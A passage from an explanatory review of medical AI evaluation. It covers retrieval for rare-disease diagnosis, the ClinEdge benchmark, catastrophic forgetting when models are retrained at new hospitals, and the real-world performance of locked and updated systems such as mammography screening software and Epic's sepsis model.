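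Retrieval did not cause such damage, and it raised accuracy on the 396 diseases by 2.5 points. That is about 109 more correct diagnoses among 4,342 cases, but 86% were still wrong. The original model's pretraining data may also have covered many of these diseases, since the model got 11% of cases right without retrieval. The experiment therefore tests retrieval on diseases missing from fine-tuning, which is an easier problem than diseases missing from all of the model's training data.

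Larger systems have gained more. DeepRare combines a language model with retrieval and several rounds of reasoning. In figures that Nguyen and colleagues collected, it raised the top-1 accuracy of DeepSeek-V3 from about 26% to 57% across seven benchmarks. On Phenopacket Store, the RareSeek model reached 41% when it could consult a network of facts from two rare-disease databases, while most other models scored between 19% and 24%. Neither result separates diseases the model knew from diseases it did not, and some of DeepRare's gain may come from the extra reasoning.

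DeepRare did less well on hospital records. In Chen and colleagues' tests, RaDaR, which has no search tool, beat it by 21 to 35 points at three hospitals. The form of the input explains much of this gap. DeepRare works from a standardised list of the patient's signs, while RaDaR used the full notes. When RaDaR received only the list, its accuracy at one hospital fell from 67% to 35%, about the same as DeepRare's.

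A diagnostic system can also fail because its search misses the disease. *CausalOdyssey* (Chen, 2026) describes a system that draws up a shortlist of 30 diseases, which a language model, Gemma 4 26B, then reorders. For 30% of patients, the right diagnosis was not on the shortlist, so reordering could not put it first. LIRICAL, an older tool without a language model, found more than half of those missing diagnoses, which suggests that a better search would help.

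Retrieval can therefore let a locked model name a disease it was never trained to diagnose, if the library covers the disease and the patient's recorded signs lead the search to it. The second condition is harder to meet for the patient with alveolar proteinosis in the opening example. These systems work from text, so someone has to describe the film first. If the description reads "fluid from a failing heart", the search will return articles about heart failure.

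### ClinEdge and cases that experts expected to be hard

A patient can also be unusual without having a rare disease. In October 2026, Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan published *ClinEdge*, a benchmark of 32 real cases, mostly in orthopaedics. Many involve a common injury with either an uncommon complication, such as an easily overlooked second fracture, or a history that conflicts with the X-ray. All but one include an image.

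The researchers tested seven systems through their public websites and apps at the highest reasoning settings:

| System | Cases passed, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot (Think Deeper) | 8 |
| Sarvam 105B | 8 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 7 |
| Perplexity Sonar 2.0 | 7 |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 5 |
| DeepSeek Vision | 5 |

The systems passed 47 of 224 evaluations, or 21%. The differences between them are too small to rank them. Four of Perplexity's failures were runs it did not complete for technical reasons. The paper gives no dates for the runs, which matters because some systems gave different answers to the same case on different days. That could be ordinary variation between runs, or a company may have updated its product in between.

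An orthopaedic surgeon wrote the cases and first graded each answer against what had happened to the patient. A panel of 19 physicians then reviewed every case and grade. For the 21 open-ended cases, a system passed if acting on its answer would have been acceptable care. For the 11 multiple-choice cases, it needed both the right option and sound reasoning. In one of these, all seven systems chose the right option, but three failed because they had misread the image.

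Many failures began with an incomplete reading of the image, in which systems found one abnormality and missed others. On a film of a 25-year-old with two fractures after a road accident, only two systems identified both. On another film, all seven missed a hidden hip fracture. Some failed to recognise metal implants, and one answer described a fracture and an operation that had never happened.

Systems also failed because of their treatment plans or because they relied too much on the written history. They tended to recommend more treatment than the patient needed. In the one case without an image, the symptoms sounded alarming but the text contained a harmless explanation, and six of the seven systems recommended tests for serious disease. No system expressed uncertainty or declined to answer in any case that it failed.

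Question format also changed the results. Six patients appeared twice, once in a multiple-choice question and once in an open one. In 16 of the 42 comparisons, a system passed one version and failed the other. A system can pass an open question by mentioning several reasonable options, and it can learn of a finding it had overlooked from the choices in a multiple-choice question.

### Did ClinEdge select cases because models failed them?

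Selecting cases this way would make the scores nearly meaningless as a measure of ability. Suppose a researcher starts with 200 difficult cases, a model solves 150, and the researcher keeps 32 of the 50 it got wrong. The model would score zero on the benchmark, although it solved three-quarters of the original cases. Other models that make similar errors would also score badly.

Sharma and colleagues describe a different rule. A case qualified if it had a feature that experienced clinicians expected to defeat pattern matching, so it did not have to be tested on a model first. The models' errors still influenced the benchmark, because several of the wrong options in the multiple-choice questions are answers that the systems had given to open questions. This makes the systems unusually likely to choose those options, and it probably helps explain why the paper found that most systems chose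 the same wrong option in nine of the 11 questions.

The scores look like the result of such a design. Six systems passed two of the 11 multiple-choice cases and one passed three, while random guessing among three to five options would get two to four right. But tempting options cannot explain the results on the open-ended cases, where the pass rate was also only 22%.

No physicians took the test, which is a larger gap in the evidence. Sharma and colleagues consider the cases suitable for a surgical trainee, but without trainees' scores nobody can tell whether 21% reflects a weakness of AI or the difficulty of the cases and the strictness of the grading. They plan to add a physician comparison. They also disclose that they may sell evaluations on the 28 cases they kept private, which gives them a commercial interest in a benchmark on which models score poorly.

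The 90% accuracy on rare orthopaedic diseases is consistent with these results. A model can learn from text what it needs to name a disease from its description, even if the disease is rare. ClinEdge mostly requires a system to notice everything on a film and choose a treatment for one patient, so a model that can accurately name rare bone diseases could still overlook a second fracture.

### How often failures happen in practice

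Benchmark builders choose how many rare or difficult cases to include, so a system's failure rate on a benchmark can't be read as its failure rate in a hospital. Suppose a system fails on 79% of cases like those in ClinEdge and 5% of all others. Its overall failure rate is 5.7% if such cases make up one patient in 100, and 12.4% if they make up one in ten. Only the 79% is an estimate from ClinEdge, and Sharma and colleagues warn against reading it as an everyday failure rate.

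Most rare-disease benchmarks also don't measure false alarms, because every patient in them has a rare disease. In a hypothetical clinic with 10,000 patients, ten of whom have a rare disease, a system with a top-1 accuracy of 43% would put the right disease first for about four of the ten. If it also put a rare disease first for 2% of the other patients, about 200 people would get a misleading suggestion that the benchmark would not count.

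Benchmarks also leave out patients whose disease nobody identified, since a test case needs a known answer. The 113 patients in the RaDaR study had all reached a major hospital and eventually received a diagnosis, and 96% had sought help elsewhere first. Patients who were never diagnosed may have had milder or more unusual forms of the same diseases, and a model's accuracy on them is unknown.

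## Experiments that compare locked with updated models

Finding out whether updating a model helps requires running the original and updated versions on the same patients, which benchmarks of locked models do not do. Several groups have made this comparison, some at new hospitals and some over periods of up to ten years. None of the experiments described here reports results separately for rare and common conditions, although that breakdown would be the most useful for this subject. They do measure how updating improves or worsens performance for more ordinary patients.

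### Breathing tubes at 23 hospitals

Patients who cannot breathe unaided may need a tube down the windpipe. Doctors then take a chest X-ray to check that the tip sits a safe distance above the carina, the point where the windpipe divides, because a tube that goes too deep may ventilate only one lung. Emma Chen and colleagues tested a model that measures this distance in a 2025 NEJM AI paper, using X-rays of 2,313 adults in intensive care at 23 hospitals in 12 countries.

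*Improving Medical AI Accuracy through Continual Learning* (2025), an account by Osaka Metropolitan University, one of the participating institutions, describes three versions of the model. The first was the original, and the second was trained further on about 50 X-rays from the hospital that was going to use it. The third was sent from hospital to hospital and trained on about 50 X-rays at each, so no hospital had to share its images. The mean error, compared with radiologists' measurements, was 16.39 mm for the original, 12.49 mm for the version trained at one hospital and 10.58 mm for the one trained at many.

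Fifty local X-rays were therefore enough for about two-thirds of the improvement. The rest came from other hospitals, and performance kept improving as more of them contributed, according to Doctor Penguin's *Week 262*, a newsletter that Chen co-writes. The travelling model could have trained on up to 1,150 X-rays, compared with 50 for the single-hospital version. None of the three versions trained on all the X-rays at once, so the travelling model's advantage may come from more varied data rather than from learning in sequence.

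The travelling model also finished training before each hospital used it, so it is a versioned model. The study is good evidence for retraining a model at new sites, but it did not test a model that learns from patients while it is in use.

The mean error also doesn't show how a model performs on rare cases, because a few very large errors can be averaged with many small ones. If 90% of the measurements were off by 5 mm and the other 10% by 61 mm, the mean would still be 10.6 mm. Removing a patient's lung, for example, can pull the windpipe to one side. If one X-ray in 1,000 showed this, a hospital's 50 training images would have about a 5% chance of including one. The roughly 1,160 test images would include about one, and a 60 mm error on it would raise the mean by only 0.05 mm.

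### What the original hospital loses

An updated model can have a low error at the newest hospital but no longer work at the first one. In *Regulating AI Adaptation*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested models at both. They trained each model to detect pneumothorax using X-rays from Stanford, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, or the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They then retrained it on 5,000 X-rays from one of the other sites, adjusting all the parameters without protection against forgetting.

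| Trained at | Retrained at | AUC at the new site, before and after | AUC at the original site, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Beth Israel | 0.830, 0.867 | 0.853, 0.688 |
| Stanford | NIH | 0.823, 0.835 | 0.853, 0.632 |
| Beth Israel | Stanford | 0.799, 0.821 | 0.878, 0.717 |
| Beth Israel | NIH | 0.782, 0.850 | 0.878, 0.610 |
| NIH | Stanford | 0.727, 0.809 | 0.835, 0.739 |
| NIH | Beth Israel | 0.645, 0.883 | 0.835, 0.691 |

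The researchers found that moving a model to a new site lowered its AUC by as much as 0.18 before retraining. Retraining raised AUC at the new site in all six cases, by an average of 0.075 and by almost 0.24 in the best case. But AUC at the original site fell by an average of 0.176, and in five of the six cases the loss was larger than the gain. The Stanford model gained only 0.012 at NIH, which could be due to chance, and lost 0.221 at its original site.

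A hospital that treats only its own patients may not mind this loss, and a company could keep the old version for its old customers. The loss matters if the company sends one updated model to everyone. It also matters if the model learned about rare diseases from the original training set, since 5,000 new films may well include no cases of them. Wu and colleagues tested only pneumothorax, which appeared in both the old and new films, and the models still got much worse at detecting it on the old films.

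Some of that loss may come from differences in reporting standards among the three sites rather than true forgetting, because a retrained model may have learned the new site's criteria for pneumothorax. The retraining method was also about as basic as possible, and replay can prevent much of the damage.

In *A Domain Incremental Continual Learning Benchmark for ICU Time Series Model Transportability*, King, Krueger and colleagues (2026) trained a model on intensive-care records from Beth Israel, then retrained it on records from hospitals in one of four US regions. One task was to recognise 25 conditions from measurements such as heart rate and temperature. Before retraining, the model's average AUC at Beth Israel was 0.763. After plain retraining on hospitals in the South, its average AUC across the old and new sites was 0.662. Replaying 500 stored patient stays raised this to 0.728, and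 combining modified replay with elastic weight consolidation (the penalty on changing important parameters) raised it to 0.744. The penalty alone made no difference.

Replay did not always help. When models predicted death within the next 24 hours and the new hospitals were in the Northeast, plain retraining scored 0.864 and standard replay scored 0.839. King and colleagues suggest that the model forgot little because the new region's patients were already similar to the old ones.

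The average gives the 25 conditions equal weight, but the paper does not report results for individual conditions. Even the least common appeared in at least about 0.5% of stays in the South. Some conditions became much less common after the move, such as uncomplicated diabetes, which fell from 19% of stays at Beth Israel to under 1% in the South, perhaps because of how hospitals record it. A separate AUC for uncomplicated diabetes would have shown whether the model maintained its performance on a condition that was rare in its new data. The experiment compares ways of updating only with one another, so it does not show whether any of them worked better than leaving the original model unchanged.

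### Retraining the same model repeatedly

A model used for years may be updated many times, and these updates can affect individual patients even when average performance holds steady. *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates* (Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues, 2026) examined this with records of 496 people under 20 with type 1 diabetes. The model predicted high-risk weeks, in which blood sugar would stay above 250 mg/dL for at least three hours on more than three occasions.

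The researchers split each of four datasets into six chronological batches and compared four policies: keeping the model locked, retraining it on all the data so far, retraining it on only the latest batch, and retraining it on a random sample of all earlier batches, about the size of one batch. The table gives the results from their analysis by caregivers' education. The sensitivity gap is the difference in sensitivity between children of more and less educated caregivers. The arbitrariness score measures how much predictions depend on chance differences in the training sample, and lower is better.

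| Policy | AUC | Sensitivity gap (percentage points) | Arbitrariness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked | 0.59 | 25 | 0.10 |
| Latest batch only | 0.60 | 20 | 0.11 |
| Random sample of all batches | 0.64 | 15 | 0.09 |
| All data so far | 0.64 | 17 | 0.07 |

Retraining on only the latest batch was barely better than not retraining. The random sample was about the same size as that batch but matched the full data on AUC, so the benefit came from covering a longer period rather than from more data. This supports keeping old cases, as the theory suggests, but a random sample would still drop most cases of a rare disease.

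The fairness results are less clear. Bilionis and colleagues write that retraining on the latest batch consistently widened the gaps between groups, but in their averages that policy had the smallest sensitivity gap between boys and girls (13 points, compared with 21 for the locked model and 16 for full retraining). Because the gaps varied so much and the datasets had 99 to 181 people, a difference of a few points may mean little.

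Up to 7% of predictions flipped between high and low risk from one version of the model to the next. A child's predictions counted as unstable if more than a fifth of them flipped across the updates. Predictions were unstable for 4.2% of older children and 1.3% of younger ones, and for 5.4% of children from lower-income households and 3.6% of those from higher-income ones. These differences did not always show up in the AUC.

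Predictions could change a lot even without new data. Among models that performed almost equally well after full retraining, any two disagreed on about 20% to 32% of predictions. D'Amour and colleagues' underspecified models had the same property. An update can therefore replace one acceptable model with another that makes different predictions for many of the same children. The model was weak to begin with, and a more accurate one would probably change its predictions less often.

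A flip rate is an average too, so an update that stopped detecting a rare disease would barely change it.

Bilionis and colleagues also tested a system that could abstain from making a prediction. It calculated the average distance between each new week of data and the most similar weeks in the training set, and abstained if that distance was unusually large. This generally improved performance on the remaining cases, and in several datasets the system set aside patients whose predictions flipped often. But it abstained on more than a tenth of the weeks for 8.4% of children from lower-income households, compared with 5.3% of those from higher-income ones.

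This rule would probably miss a rare disease that looks ordinary, as would the similarity filter in Daouk and colleagues' kidney system. Updating can also change which patients count as unusual. If the training set contains only the latest batch, a kind of patient the system used to recognise may count as unusual again.

### Health records over years and during COVID-19

*Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* provides the clearest evidence that locked models perform worse over time. It compared locked and retrained models that predict which children in an emergency department will need admission to hospital. The locked model's AUC fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024, while the AUC with weekly retraining fell only from 0.851 to 0.838. The locked model also increasingly underestimated the risk for the children most likely to be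 admitted, while the retrained model's calibration improved.

Monthly retraining did about as well as weekly retraining, with average AUCs of 0.844 and 0.843. So for a common outcome like admission, a company could get nearly all the benefit of updating by releasing a fixed version each month, and it could test each version before release.

Updating a model may not improve its performance when little has changed since it was trained. *Machine learning and clinician predictions of antibiotic resistance in Enterobacterales bloodstream infections* compared an original model, a fully retrained one and an incrementally updated one on patients from 2023. Resistance to the seven antibiotics had been fairly stable, and the three models performed similarly.

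COVID-19 was a much more abrupt change. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (2025), Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues used records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals to predict death within two weeks. They trained a model on data from 2010 to 2018 and simulated its use from March 2019 to August 2020. A monitoring program checked incoming data for changes, without needing data on who had died, and triggered an update when it found one. The best results came from updating every 120 days on the previous 60 days of data.

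The updated model did better than the locked one during the pandemic, but the reported improvement in AUC, 0.44, is hard to believe. Because AUC cannot exceed 1, the locked model would have had to score 0.56 or less, which is close to guessing. Earlier in the same paper, the model's AUC ranges from 0.75 to 0.87 across the groups of diagnoses discussed. An improvement is plausible, but the 0.44 figure is probably an error or refers to some other quantity.

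The Toronto study also found the drawbacks of updating seen elsewhere. Training for longer during an update caused catastrophic forgetting, and adding more data from community hospitals made the model steadily worse at academic ones. Shifts affected some patients much more than others. After one hospital changed how often it ordered a blood test used to diagnose heart failure, AUC fell by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system. Subasri and colleagues report the effects of shifts for broad groups of diagnoses, but compare locked and updated models only for all patients together.

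A locked model's decline also depends on how its maker trained it. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) describes ADAPT, a training method meant to help a fixed model withstand later changes. When the researchers tested models on records from Duke, a health system outside the training data, ADAPT's performance fell by 2.64% in two years, compared with 11.5% for a model trained on only the most recent year of data. An experiment that uses a poorly prepared locked model as its baseline will therefore exaggerate the benefit of updating. The result also suggests that a model updated without older data may decline quickly until its next update.

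The largest comparison covers 1.74 million operations at US veterans' hospitals. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) trained models on operations from 2013 to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days, then followed the models until 2023. They kept one set locked and updated the other whenever its predicted risks drifted too far from actual outcomes, which happened twice for death, four times for pneumonia and six times for readmission.

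Updating affected overall performance more than it affected differences by race and sex. Those differences narrowed after some updates and widened after others. An update can therefore improve a model's average performance while making it less fair.

These updates were recalibrations. A recalibration might change a predicted risk from 5% to 7% for every patient with that score, but it cannot distinguish between two patients who have the same score. It therefore could not have helped with a rare complication that the 2013 model had failed to learn, and the study did not test whether further training would have helped.

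### Forgetting when some diseases are rarer than others

Continual learning researchers have looked more directly at unequal numbers of cases. In *Addressing Imbalance for Class Incremental Learning in Medical Image Classification*, Hao, Ni and colleagues (2024) trained a network to recognise seven types of skin lesion from 10,015 images. One type made up 67% of the images and the least common about 1%. The network learned three types first, then two more, then the last two. At each step it trained on all the images of the new types but only 20 stored images of each old one.

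The researchers measured forgetting as the drop from the network's highest accuracy on earlier lesions to its current accuracy on them. When distillation was the only other protection, forgetting averaged 30.4 percentage points. Two changes to the training reduced this to 8.0 points and raised average accuracy from 67.6% to 85.0%.

One change corrects for differences in the number of images per lesion. If a new lesion has 1,000 images and an old one has 20, ordinary training favours the new lesion. The correction adds the logarithm of each lesion's frequency to its score during training. To classify a stored image of the old lesion correctly, the network then has to score the old lesion at least log(1,000/20), or 3.9, higher than the new one. Another setting adjusts the balance between old and new lesions. This change alone reduced forgetting to 13.1 points.

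The other change pushes stored images of old lesions away from those of new lesions in the network's internal representation, and keeps images of the same lesion close together. Used alone, it reduced forgetting to 8.6 points, but accuracy was lower than with the frequency correction (80.2% against 83.6%).

How much the unprotected network forgot depended heavily on the order in which it learned the lesions, with a standard deviation of 11.9 points across three orders. Hao and colleagues do not report which lesions it forgot, so it may have done much worse on the rarest than on average. Even the rarest lesion had about 115 images, so it was about 230 times as common in its dataset as a condition that shows on one film in 20,000.

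A separate test used everyday photographs from the same 100 classes and varied the number of training images per class. The method's accuracy was 65.8% when every class had 500 images and 48.2% when the number per class ranged from 500 down to five. The second training set was also much smaller in total, so imbalance explains only part of the drop.

In *Prior-free Balanced Replay*, Liu and colleagues found that a network forgot rare classes faster. The photographs it forgot tended to be near the boundary between two classes, and a disproportionate share came from rare classes. This pattern is worrying for rare diseases that closely resemble common ones. The researchers' remedy beat earlier methods both when classes arrived from most to least common and when they arrived in random order, so its advantage did not depend on the rare classes coming last.

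### A model that learns only what is normal

A system could avoid needing examples of rare cases by learning from healthy images and flagging anything that looks different. *Towards Continual Visual Anomaly Detection in the Medical Domain* (Barusco, Beda and colleagues, 2025) tests whether such a system can keep learning. A fixed, pretrained network converts small patches of each healthy image into lists of numbers, and the system stores a selection of these lists in a memory bank. It flags a new image if at least one patch is unlike anything in the bank.

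The system trained on six collections of images in turn: brain, liver, retina, chest, tissue slides and a second retinal set. When it trained without separate banks, its ability to mark abnormal areas in earlier collections fell by an average of 52%. When it kept a separate bank for each collection and shrank the old banks to make room, the loss was under 1%.

The system forgot little, but it was not highly accurate. At the end, its AUC for telling healthy from abnormal images was 0.81, almost the same as that of a system given all six collections at once (0.82). Six separate systems, one for each collection, averaged 0.99. A hospital that can run separate systems for brain and chest images therefore has little reason to combine them.

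This approach might flag an X-ray of alveolar proteinosis even if it had no earlier examples, although it could not name the disease. Barusco and colleagues do not report results by disease. Wrong labels could still cause errors, because the system might treat cases as normal if they resemble a subtle case stored in the bank as healthy.

### How artificial the sequences are

To make forgetting easy to measure, researchers train a model on one group of cases at a time, such as brain images and then only liver images, or three types of skin lesion and then two different types. No hospital sees cases in such sequences, and they change both what a model forgets and how fast.

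In a real hospital, patients with common diseases keep arriving, so a model would keep training on pneumonia cases even without replay. The experiments' sequences leave out these repeated cases, so they probably exaggerate how much a model forgets common diseases. The rare lung condition would be missing from about half of one hospital's quarterly updates, and none of these experiments reproduces that pattern. A class's absence from one step may resemble it, but that class usually had its own earlier step, in which all its images arrived together.

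In the experiments, the network also receives a signal when a new group of diseases begins, and every image immediately has a correct label, which hospitals often cannot provide for rare diseases. The drop in forgetting from 30.4 to 8.0 points is good evidence that unequal numbers of cases are a cause of forgetting and that developers can counteract this effect, but it does not show how many points a hospital's model would lose.

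In the studies of health records, by contrast, patients arrive in a realistic order. But these studies predict common events such as admission, and they usually report one average for all patients.

### Why results for rare cases are missing

Most of these datasets are too small to follow a single rare disease. If a condition affects one patient in 20,000, the Toronto records would contain about seven cases, and Wu and colleagues' largest test set, with 71,238 X-rays, would contain three or four. The veterans' records from 2014 to 2023 would contain about 78, or eight a year. That might be enough to detect a large difference between locked and updated models over the decade, but not to tell when the difference arose.

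Even much larger groups can be too small to analyze separately. Davis and colleagues compared only Black and White patients by race because the other groups had too few cases. Native American patients had 11,396 of the operations after 2013, which would mean only about three deaths per quarter at the overall death rate of about 1%.

Researchers could compare more patients by pooling rare conditions. If 200 conditions each affected one patient in 20,000, together they would affect 1% of patients, or about 1,430 people in the Toronto records. That would be enough to compare a locked model with an updated one on rare conditions as a group, provided the diagnoses in the records were correct. But if the update improved performance on half of the conditions and reduced it on the other half, the pooled result could show no change.

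## Evidence from systems in clinical use

Hospitals run AI on far more patients than any of these experiments included. A sepsis model used in hundreds of hospitals has probably scored people with most known rare diseases. Learning how well it works for those patients requires counting its misses for each disease, which hardly anyone has done. There is more evidence on how locked models have performed on ordinary patients and on one new disease, COVID-19.

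### A trial with 106,000 women

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on one of the largest trials of medical AI, conducted in Swedish breast screening. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram, and the score determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The software also helped the radiologists spot cancers.

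Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial met its main aim, which was only to show that AI did not raise the rate by more than 20%.

Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, names a single software version, Transpara 1.7.0, for a trial that enrolled women over 20 months, so the model was apparently locked. A model that does not learn from its patients can therefore still improve care on average.

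The trial was too small to show whether AI also helped women with rare tumours. The published rates imply about 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the control group. A tumour type that makes up 1% of breast cancers would account for about four cases in each group. Even for a type that makes up 10%, there would be only about 42 and 36 cases, too few to reliably detect a difference in sensitivity of less than about 20 percentage points. Gommers and colleagues found that AI improved sensitivity for invasive cancers but not for in-situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue.

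The trial also measured radiologists working with AI, not AI alone. A radiologist could catch a rare tumour that the software had scored low. But only one radiologist, instead of two, read each low-scoring mammogram, so there was no second radiologist to catch a tumour the first one missed.

### What a new version changed

ScreenPoint Medical has since released version 2.1 of Transpara, with a changed model architecture and added training data from more clinics and makes of mammography machine. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, ran both versions on the same 117,709 examinations from Norway's screening programme. The AUC rose from 0.908 to 0.928. The software scores each examination from 1 to 10, and the table shows how many received a 10.

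| Examinations with the top score | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers that radiologists found at screening (737) | 642 | 689 |
| Interval cancers (200) | 90 | 89 |
| All examinations (117,709) | 11,963 | 12,605 |

Overall, 81 cancers gained the top score under the new version and 35 lost it, a net increase of 46. Among interval cancers, 23 gained it and 24 lost it. Both radiologists had originally judged the mammogram normal for 20 of those 24, so the old version had flagged cancers that they missed.

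Ten invasive cancers found at screening lost the top score. Six of them were grade 3, the most abnormal-looking and aggressive grade, compared with about 24% of all invasive cancers found at screening. Ten cases are too few to establish a pattern, but an auditor could sensibly start with them. Larsen and colleagues could find them because both versions were fixed and could score the same mammograms.

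### Sepsis alerts

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, the medical records company Epic Systems released a model that warns hospital staff when a patient may be developing it. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes the first version as having "static coefficients", which makes it a locked model.

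Hundreds of hospitals adopted the sepsis model before outside researchers had tested it widely. Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues (2026), in *From Algorithm to Bedside*, summarise the best-known evaluation, at a large academic centre. The model had an AUC of 0.63 and missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all hospital stays. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in external evaluations.

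Sepsis is common, so a shortage of examples does not explain these failures. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, found it in 3.3% of 227,091 hospital visits. They suggest that the first version of the model did badly partly because it generalised poorly to new hospitals and partly because it used antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors who prescribe antibiotics often already suspect an infection, so this predictor is a shortcut, like the chest drain in X-rays of a collapsed lung.

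Epic released a second version in 2022 and lets health systems tune it on their own past data before use. Wong and colleagues compared the two versions at four US health systems. The second had AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first. This is good evidence that a versioned model can improve on a poor locked one. The comparison does not show how much the local data contributed, because Epic also switched to a different type of model and all four health systems had tuned the second version.

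The new version still raises many false alarms. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. That threshold ranged from 14 to 37 out of 100 across hospitals, so using one hospital's threshold at another could have missed many cases.

The second version did worst at the two single specialist referral hospitals, with AUCs of 0.82 and 0.85. At the two systems that included community or safety-net hospitals, the AUCs were 0.90 and 0.92. Wong and colleagues suggest the difference arises because referral hospitals have more complex patients and more sepsis that begins during a hospital stay, which is harder to predict. Patients with rare diseases also tend to go to referral hospitals, so the model may do worse on them too, but the study did not examine them separately.

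These figures omit some misses. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, so a case that both the model and the doctors overlooked did not count as a miss. The study also excluded between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases at each site because the patients met the criteria within the first hour, before a blood count was available. Epic considers the model's scores unreliable in that situation.

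Hospitals may keep using an old version after a better one is released. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version, almost three years after the second came out.

### COVID-19 as an unseen condition

In early 2020, models already in use began making predictions for patients with a disease absent from the training data. The models' performance depended largely on what they were predicting.

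Lunit, a South Korean company, sold software to detect several kinds of abnormality on chest X-rays. It had trained the software on about 90,000 films, of which 6,903 showed pneumonia and none had been chosen to represent COVID-19. *COVID-19 pneumonia on chest X-rays* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2021) tested the software on films from 80 patients with COVID-19 and 92 without. Its AUC for detecting pneumonia was 0.790, about the same as the 0.784 averaged by five chest radiologists and well above the 0.650 averaged by five other doctors. It raised more false alarms than the radiologists, with a specificity of 55% against their 67%.

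A locked model can therefore detect signs of an unseen condition if they resemble something the model has learned. COVID-19 pneumonia looks much like other pneumonias, and the software only had to flag an abnormality, not name the disease. The comparison was also fairly easy because none of the 92 patients without COVID-19 had pneumonia on a CT scan.

*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts from Epic's first sepsis model in the weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. Part of the increase came from cancelled operations, which kept many healthier patients out of hospital. If only patients without alerts had stayed away, the share would have risen to about 14%. The rest of the rise came from a 43% increase in the total number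 of alerts.

The University of Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020, after nurses complained that there were too many. Wong and colleagues did not measure the alerts' accuracy, and some of the extra alerts may have been correct, since many COVID-19 patients were dangerously ill. But even a correct alert could prompt the wrong treatment, because hospitals had designed their response to sepsis alerts mainly for bacterial infections.

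The US Veterans Health Administration uses a model that estimates each veteran's risk of hospitalization or death within 90 days. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) applied the model's fixed coefficients to the records of more than 5 million veterans a year and found little change before the pandemic. But from the first year of the study to the last, the share of high-risk veterans who were hospitalized or died within 90 days fell from 18.3% to 14.3%.

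Most of that fall occurred because the outcomes became less common, dropping from 3.8% of veterans to 3.0%. The high-risk group was always the top 10% of scores, so more of its members had to be false alarms, even if the model ranked veterans as well as before. With sensitivity and the false-alarm rate unchanged, the drop in outcomes alone would have reduced the figure from 18.3% to about 15%. Some of these false alarms may have been people who were seriously ill but avoided hospital because of the pandemic.

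Recalibration would not have helped here, because it usually keeps patients in the same order, so the same veterans would have remained in the top 10%. Kolla and colleagues recommend recalibration for small, frequent shifts and retraining for large, lasting ones. The model's AUC stayed stable throughout, although its predicted risks had become inaccurate for the veterans at highest risk.

A model in Amsterdam that predicts whether an emergency patient's blood culture will grow bacteria needed no correction, even though its developers had trained it without any COVID-19 patients. *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* (Schinkel, Boerman and colleagues, 2023) describes running the model in the background for a year from October 2021, without showing doctors its predictions. The average AUC was 0.78, in line with earlier tests, and no month fell outside the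 expected range.

With about 250 patients a month, the monthly AUC varied from 0.68 to 0.86 without triggering a warning. COVID-19 patients made up about one visit in nine, so the model could have done noticeably worse on them without changing the monthly AUC much.

### Why incident reports seldom reveal missed rare diseases

Regulators also learn about failures from incident reports. In the United States, device makers must report deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused, as well as malfunctions that could cause them. Hospitals have a narrower duty, and individual doctors can choose whether to report. The system works best when a device visibly breaks, but a model that misclassifies alveolar proteinosis as heart failure shows no obvious malfunction.

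Before anyone can report such a miss, a doctor has to make the correct diagnosis, perhaps months later and at another hospital. Someone then has to check the model's output for the original film and decide that the error was a device problem rather than a difficult case. In a hypothetical example, a model misses 80 patients with a rare disease in a year. Doctors eventually diagnose half of them, someone checks the model's output for a quarter of those diagnosed, and one check in ten leads to a report. The regulator then receives one report for the 80 misses.

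Nobody will report a miss if the doctor trusts the model and makes the same mistake. Abdelqader and colleagues cite an experiment in which incorrect AI suggestions swayed radiologists at every level of experience, especially inexperienced ones.

A regulator cannot calculate a failure rate from even a detailed report without knowing how many similar patients the model handled correctly, and the regulator does not have that number. A small number of reports about rare diseases is therefore no evidence that the model rarely misses those diseases.

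### How much learning after release exists

Wu and colleagues reviewed updates to FDA-authorised AI devices and found that makers had reported retraining fewer than 2% of the devices on new data. Makers had reported other updates, either new functions or new marketing claims, for nearly a quarter. The true share of retrained devices may be higher, because some changes don't require a new submission. The 2024 count covers retraining in distinct steps, so continual learning must be even rarer.

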